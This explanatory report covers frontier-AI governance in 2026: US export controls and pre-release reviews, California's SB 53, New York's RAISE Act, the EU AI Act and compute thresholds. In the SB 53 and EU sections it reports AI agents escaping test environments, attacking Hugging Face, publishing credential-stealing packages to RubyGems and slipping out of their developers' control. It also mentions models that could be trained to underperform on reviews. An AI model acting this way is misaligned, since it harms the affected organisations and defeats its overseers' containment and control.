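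Anthropic described these commitments as a mix of existing practice and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained by applying the controls. But the first commitment closely resembles the early access that the executive order could only invite companies to provide.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

Without issuing a legal order, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI in late June to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who discussed the model with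 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June and gave the government the names of the participants. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. It presented the arrangement as the quickest route to a general release while the administration worked out a repeatable process. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the first partners got access.

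The White House and OpenAI disagree about whether the government approved the release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted", and added that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI itself had said it received a green light from the government's leadership.

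The government may also be influencing which customers get early access to models. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the administration was deciding which organisations could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously made that choice themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

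Neither intervention kept the capability scarce for long. OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5, a rough match for Mythos Preview, since April. In November, less than five months after Commerce barred foreigners from Mythos 5, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. The June actions gave defenders a few weeks, but only those on the approved lists could use the new models during that time.

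### Is using a model an export?

The June letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. To rely on either, Commerce must show that export law covers an AI model and that letting a person use the model counts as an export.

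The law firm Mayer Brown considers both claims new. Under the statute, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter did not identify that other thing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on the export of model weights, but it did not cover models as such, and the Trump administration dropped it.

The second claim is harder to defend. Export law covers sending an item abroad and also releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS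 had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the bureau does not have it yet.

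Commerce's best reply is probably distillation. If a foreign company can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, access to those answers may eventually transfer much of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can reconstruct something like the source code from it, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison favours Anthropic on the law, but distillation may be the more serious problem in practice.

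The essay also considers the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop an item already under export control. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. However, the June letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

The letter's reach also does not match its legal basis. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the fear that foreign intelligence services would want them, but it found no precedent for using that fear to restrict access by ordinary foreign users, such as a Canadian accountant.

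Under export law, Commerce would have a stronger case for controlling the transfer of a model's weights than the sale of its answers. According to the Harvard essay, giving a foreigner the weights probably is a release of technology, so the letter may have been valid for the Anthropic employees who work with them directly.

Other laws also have gaps. For example, the government has used its sanctions powers to restrict cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind those powers exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary export classification with technical criteria. Companies would then know in advance which models were affected, but it would still be unclear whether hosted access is an export.

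On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington, DC. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Its main argument was that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the company no longer needed the court to restore its access. Courts generally avoid ruling on orders that are no longer in effect, and whether Commerce exceeded its authority appears to remain unresolved.

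Anthropic's separate case against the government gives some idea of how long such a challenge can take. In February the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Anthropic sued in March. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in the company's favour in late August, finding that officials had punished it for criticising them. The ruling took about five months, roughly as long as an open-weight model takes to catch up with a closed one. Even an unlawful restriction could therefore last for most of the time that a new model has an advantage.

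### The framework of August 2026

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and chose not to publish it. On 4 August, White House staff went through the document with selected companies, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies still did not know what it contained.

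Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who had access to it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, since an early version may behave quite differently from the product.

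The framework does not cover open models, and it states that nothing in it should restrict an open model after release. An American company that planned to publish a dangerous model's weights would apparently face less government review than one that planned to keep them private, even though nobody can recall weights once they are published.

One reason for the exemption may be that the framework depends on cooperation. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of the two Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. He expected the government to deal with Chinese models through restrictions on access and government purchasing. The need for cooperation explains why the framework cannot reach Moonshot, Kimi's Chinese developer, but not why it leaves out American open models. Kyle Chan of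 the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, warned that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies.

Keeping the review framework secret also hurts smaller developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that most open-source developers had not seen the framework, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it published. Developers who don't know what reviewers look for have to guess, while competitors who know can prepare. The administration may have good reasons to hide the tests themselves, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but those reasons do not obviously apply to the rules about who must submit what, and when.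 The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank generally critical of the administration, Adam Conner argues that the government's separate measures amount to a licence when a company has to consider them together. The government decides which models are covered, who may use them early and, in practice, when the public gets them. A company may refuse to cooperate, but it has seen the Commerce Department take Anthropic's newest models offline with a single letter. In Conner's view, OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 because it understood this threat.

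The White House argues that companies choose whether to take part and that the executive order bars mandatory licensing. The order's wording only prevents agencies from basing a licence on Section 3, so this argument is weaker than it sounds. The timing supports the White House more strongly. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment is less likely to be the whole explanation for its cooperation.

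Both accounts may be partly right. OpenAI may have wanted the government's help and also known that refusing would be risky. A company that released a model over officials' objections would provide a clearer test, but it would risk losing the product.

Conner's deeper concern is that, without public rules, a president could abuse this power by delaying one company's model while letting through a competitor's, or by giving one political party early access before an election. These examples are hypothetical, but the court's finding that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic makes them harder to dismiss. Conner does not argue that the government should have no such power, and grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

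Anthropic takes a similar position. It objected to the June letter but argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should decide, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. A government that must publish its reasons and defend them in court will act more slowly against a real danger. A law could reduce this delay by allowing a short emergency restriction that expires unless a court or Congress extends it.

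### What Congress could change

Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These limits would also apply to restrictions on open-weight models. Conner sees two bills introduced in 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

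Other proposals focus on testing. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, risk assessment and security tests for frontier models. Mandatory tests would close one gap in the executive order, which lets developers decline to take part. But they would not stop a release unless the law also set consequences for failing.

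The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it illegal to build some AI models, whereas the June letter restricted access to finished ones. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law.

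## What do California, New York and the European Union require of developers?

Unlike the US Congress, California, New York and the European Union have passed binding safety laws for developers of frontier models. All three require large developers to assess how dangerous their models are, document how they manage the danger and report serious incidents. None requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

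### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed state senator Scott Wiener's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Wiener.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than a set amount of compute. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have more duties. Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries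 out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs a model like Mythos Preview may therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. In the framework, the company explains how it decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law lists the topics but leaves the content to the company. The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

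A developer must also publish a transparency report on a new model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it deploys the model. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and say whether, and to what extent, outside evaluators took part. These duties apply to open-weight releases too, because the law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy.

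*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue for. Smaller developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause sets no fine for them if they don't.

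### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed substantially from California's SB 53, but the final version is close to it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments define large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The final law also left out third-party audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, whereas SB 53 does protect whistleblowers.

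New York will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) calls a marked departure from California's 15 days. New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

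The larger difference may be that New York is creating an office to oversee large developers, who will fund it through assessments. The office will sit within the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to make and enforce rules as broad. California's law has the state's emergency office receive reports but creates no comparable regulator, so New York may find it easier to tighten its requirements without passing another law.

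### The first year of SB 53

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. California concluded that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a difficult judgement for a company to make about itself. A foreign intelligence service could therefore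 copy the weights of the most capable model in California, and the developer might have no duty to report it under SB 53. The part of the law that protects whistleblowers uses a wider definition, under which theft of weights also counts if it causes property damage.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recommends making weight theft, autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's controls reportable even if no one is hurt. It also criticizes the reporting duty for requiring only a short description of the incident, not letting the emergency office demand a follow-up, and covering only models above the compute threshold. Public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was above that threshold.

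In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company under older, more general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

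The older laws may be more powerful than SB 53. Their civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. However, a court has to decide whether broad rules about business practices and nuisances apply to the testing of an AI model, and that could take years.

It is still hard to judge how well SB 53 works in ordinary cases, because the emergency office keeps incident reports confidential and its first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Ziosi (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, sees the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. On that view, the gap in incident reporting is especially damaging because it deprives the state of evidence needed to improve the law.

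Newsom's administration wants to go much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing during training and deployment, and be able to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. Under the proposal, the state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. These are recommendations and would need new legislation. Newsom has already signed two narrower laws. SB 813 covers independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

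### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from making these rules, so far with limited success. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. An executive order that December created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

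An executive order cannot repeal a state law; only an act of Congress or a successful court challenge can override one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found no federal law in place as of June 2026. States have kept legislating. Illinois approved a frontier law, SB 315, that requires third-party evaluation, which California and New York had both considered and dropped.

The administration's concern about conflicting rules has some basis, since a developer may soon face different deadlines in different states for reporting the same incident. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California's emergency office accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is about as strict or stricter. A national law could use the same approach to make state rules consistent without reducing protection, but a law that replaced state rules with purely voluntary ones would leave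 the United States without binding safety rules for frontier models.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training compute exceeds a set threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. CSIS notes that the EU regime covers more models than any US state law and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

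Article 55 gives the providers of these models four main duties. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees models.

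The EU AI Act exempts providers that publish a model's weights under a free licence from preparing some of the technical documentation, but Article 53 withdraws this exemption for models with systemic risk. The exemption is based on the assumption that publishing a model already gives outsiders much of the information in that documentation, but publication does not make a dangerous capability safer.

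Incident reporting under the Act is also weak, because a cyberattack that damages nothing physical may not qualify as a "serious incident". The Act took its definition of that term from its older rules on AI systems, such as software for medical devices. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches" to the list, but they do not bind the courts.

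OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The two cases suggest that what the AI Office learns depends partly on how companies interpret an unclear definition.

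### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet them. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and names four dangers that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

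For each danger, the company decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model, adds safeguards and tests again. If the risk is still unacceptable by its own criteria, it must not release the model. The company sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the company cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

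The chapter requires signatories to make a first report within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of weights), ten days of a death and 15 days of most other serious harm. Unlike SB 53, the Code therefore requires signatories to report the theft of weights even if nobody is hurt.

A signatory to the Code must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, unless the model is less capable than one that can already be downloaded. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it also means that each stronger open-weight release reduces the number of closed models that signatories must protect.

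The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that they meet its requirements in some other way. Özcan and colleagues point out that the Code applies the same core safety measures to open and closed models and, because nobody can monitor a downloaded copy, encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release.

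### The Commission's new powers

For the first year after the duties began, the Commission could advise companies but not punish them. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) describes the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through hosted access or other means, including the source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

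OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first to face these powers. Both have disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

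Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and OpenAI did not plan an attack on a real company.

The Institute for Law & AI offers a better argument for the Commission. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, during the incident but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. An incident is reportable even if its link to a marketed model is only indirect, so a proper report would also have to describe the unreleased model's part. The Act also requires adversarial testing, so it would be odd to treat such tests as outside its scope.

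This argument would not work if every model involved had been used only internally. If a company kept its most capable model for its own use and the model caused harm in Europe during a test, the company could plausibly claim that it owed the AI Office no report. SB 53 is clearer because it explicitly covers internal use, although its high thresholds for harm exclude most such incidents.

### Can any of them stop a release beforehand?

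None of the three authorities reviews models and approves them for release. They differ in what they can do once a model is out.

| Law | What the developer owes by the time of release | Can the authority veto the release? | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A published transparency report; for large developers, a safety framework and risk summaries | No | Sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation |
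| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar published documents | No | Impose or seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation, risk reduction and security; for Code signatories, a report to the AI Office | No | Evaluate the model, require changes, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider |

These laws come closest to barring a release when they hold a company to its own promises. If a company's framework under California's SB 53 rules out releasing a model above some level of danger, releasing one anyway breaks the law. But the company writes the framework and may change it. The EU has more influence before a launch, since providers know that the Commission could order them to withdraw the model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, some legal scholars think that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but that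 the EU can't enforce the rules until the model launches.

Acting after a model's release can still work if the model is hosted, because the provider can shut off access in the EU within hours, as Anthropic's response to the June export letter showed. It may achieve little for an open-weight model.

### An open-weight model from outside all three

The Chinese developer Z.AI is a realistic test of these laws because, The Next Web reported, it had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Suppose Z.AI publishes the weights of a stronger successor in January 2027, when all three laws will apply.

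California's SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies, but it would cover the new model only if Z.AI had used enough compute to train it. Chinese developers often need less compute than their American rivals to reach similar abilities. If the model were covered and Z.AI's 2026 revenue was $500 million or less, the company would have to publish a transparency report but not a safety framework, and it would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to publish the report. If its revenue was higher, the Attorney General could sue for a fine, but would then have to collect it from a company based in China.

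New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Z.AI could argue that it did none of these things there, even if New Yorkers downloaded the weights and ran them. A court might disagree but would face the same difficulty in collecting a fine.

The EU has the strongest claim because its Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes uploading a model to a public repository for download. The Commission could designate the model as a systemic risk even if it fell below the compute threshold. Z.AI would then have to appoint a representative in the EU, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. If Z.AI ignored these duties, the Commission could fine it and order it to withdraw the model, which would matter if Z.AI wanted to sell hosted access or other services in Europe.

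Even so, the order would come too late to affect copies people had already downloaded. The laws would work much better against an American company such as Amazon, which publishes open weights and has offices, customers and money in all three places. They have the least effect on the Chinese developers who currently make the most capable open-weight models.

### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism of SB 53 is that companies assess themselves. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) faults the law for not requiring independent audits or giving anyone the power to prohibit a deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers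 and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Supporters reply that AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is therefore the right starting point. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also praises the law for leaving room for experiment. Rapid change is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let companies check their own results, because an independent auditor can use whatever tests are current. Illinois has already made outside evaluation compulsory, and its experience should show whether enough qualified evaluators exist.

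Critics can point out that California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on one model. The California State Assembly's analysis shows that legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill. Defenders can answer that a public finding of dishonesty may harm a company more than the fine, particularly with business customers. But someone has to discover the dishonesty first, which is harder without audits. The EU's fines are large enough to matter, but the Commission has had the power to impose them for only four months.

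Some critics object that heavy duties could leave the field to a few rich firms, because small developers cannot afford the lawyers and safety staff of a company like Google. California and New York therefore reserve most duties for companies with high revenue. This leaves a gap if smaller companies build dangerous models, which becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". One option would be to keep the paperwork light for small firms but require all developers to test for the most dangerous capabilities before publishing a model's weights.

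## Does training compute identify the dangerous models?

Training compute identifies the largest models, but it is becoming a worse guide to the dangerous ones. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26 FLOP. In mid-2024, only a handful of models had passed the EU threshold, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which were then near the frontier. Since then, Chinese developers have used roughly 10^25 FLOP or less to build open-weight models that are a few months behind the frontier.

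### Why lawmakers count compute

A law that applies before release needs a criterion that a developer can check early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a company can estimate compute before training begins, from the planned model size and amount of data. Large developers already do this to budget for the run. A cloud provider can also check the total against its own records without seeing the model or the data.

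Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable in general. Researchers have found "scaling laws", in which a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as training compute increases. Models with lower error tend to do better on practical tasks. A developer that cuts compute to avoid regulation will therefore usually get a weaker model unless it also improves its methods.

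A compute threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments, so few university groups would cross either threshold by accident. But the links from compute to error, from error to capability, and from capability to risk are all imperfect, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

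The withdrawn US rule on exporting model weights, from January 2025, also set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), that was about double the compute behind the most advanced models of the day. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. This makes sense for an export control, since there is little point in withholding a model if foreign buyers can download a comparable one. However, each stronger open release, including a Chinese one, could have freed more American closed models from control.

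### Estimating the compute behind a model

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the active parameters, which can be far fewer than the total.

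Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just over.

The estimates for the Chinese models below use the same formula, with figures from DeepSeek (2026) and Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), and cover only pre-training. The other estimates come from Epoch AI.

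| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line, 10^25 | California line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below | Below |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
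| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Above | Probably above |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

V4-Pro probably exceeds the EU threshold, because the EU also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, and another 3% would put the model over. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into one. But 3% is well within the formula's margin of error, so only DeepSeek can settle the question.

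It is even harder to tell whether a closed model exceeds a compute threshold, because developers rarely publish its parameter count (N) or number of training tokens (D). When Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimates that Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which could put it on either side of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

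Moonshot's Kimi K3 is probably covered in Europe, where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, but not in California, where it is 10^26. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters, so training on about 16 trillion tokens would take it past the European threshold. DeepSeek used about twice that, 33 trillion tokens, for V4-Pro. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in pre-training would take about 160 trillion tokens, so K3 very likely falls below California's threshold unless Moonshot used several times as much compute for later training as for pre-training.

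### How a capable model stays under the line

The simplest way is more efficient training. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023. Kembery cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would need about 5 × 10^23 now, a twentieth as much. Progress at individual companies is uneven, but *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports that Moonshot's figures show a roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from Kimi K2 to K3. In the table, Llama 3.1-405B took about four times the compute of V4-Pro, which came out two years later and is much more capable.

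With distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, a company can benefit from compute that does not appear in its own total. The EU's count includes compute spent on generating synthetic data, which appears to cover writing the teacher's answers but not the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher. Kembery gave the early example of Microsoft's small Phi models, which were trained partly on textbook-style questions written by GPT-3.5 and matched or beat some models about twice their size.

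Developers and users can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the model runs, such as by letting it reason for longer or keeping the best of many attempts. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash at its highest effort setting performed comparably to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning, although it was trained with a quarter of the compute that would trigger the EU presumption. It still did worse than V4-Pro on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks.

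*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU threshold, the threshold in a revoked 2023 US executive order and the UK's emerging approach all leave out the compute used to run a model after training. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model could make enough attempts. This hundredfold reduction is only an illustration, because how far one kind of compute can replace the other depends on the task, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) acknowledges.

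*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and running compute. This would be a better guide to what a model can do than training compute alone, but each user chooses how much running compute to use, and nobody can observe that choice once the weights are public. A regulator would have to assume some generous amount for every model.

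Reinforcement learning after pre-training, which trains a model on tasks by rewarding its successes, adds a lot of ability for little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Fine-tuning usually uses about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and used 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training V3, and the May 2025 version of R1 scored well above V3 on Epoch AI's index.

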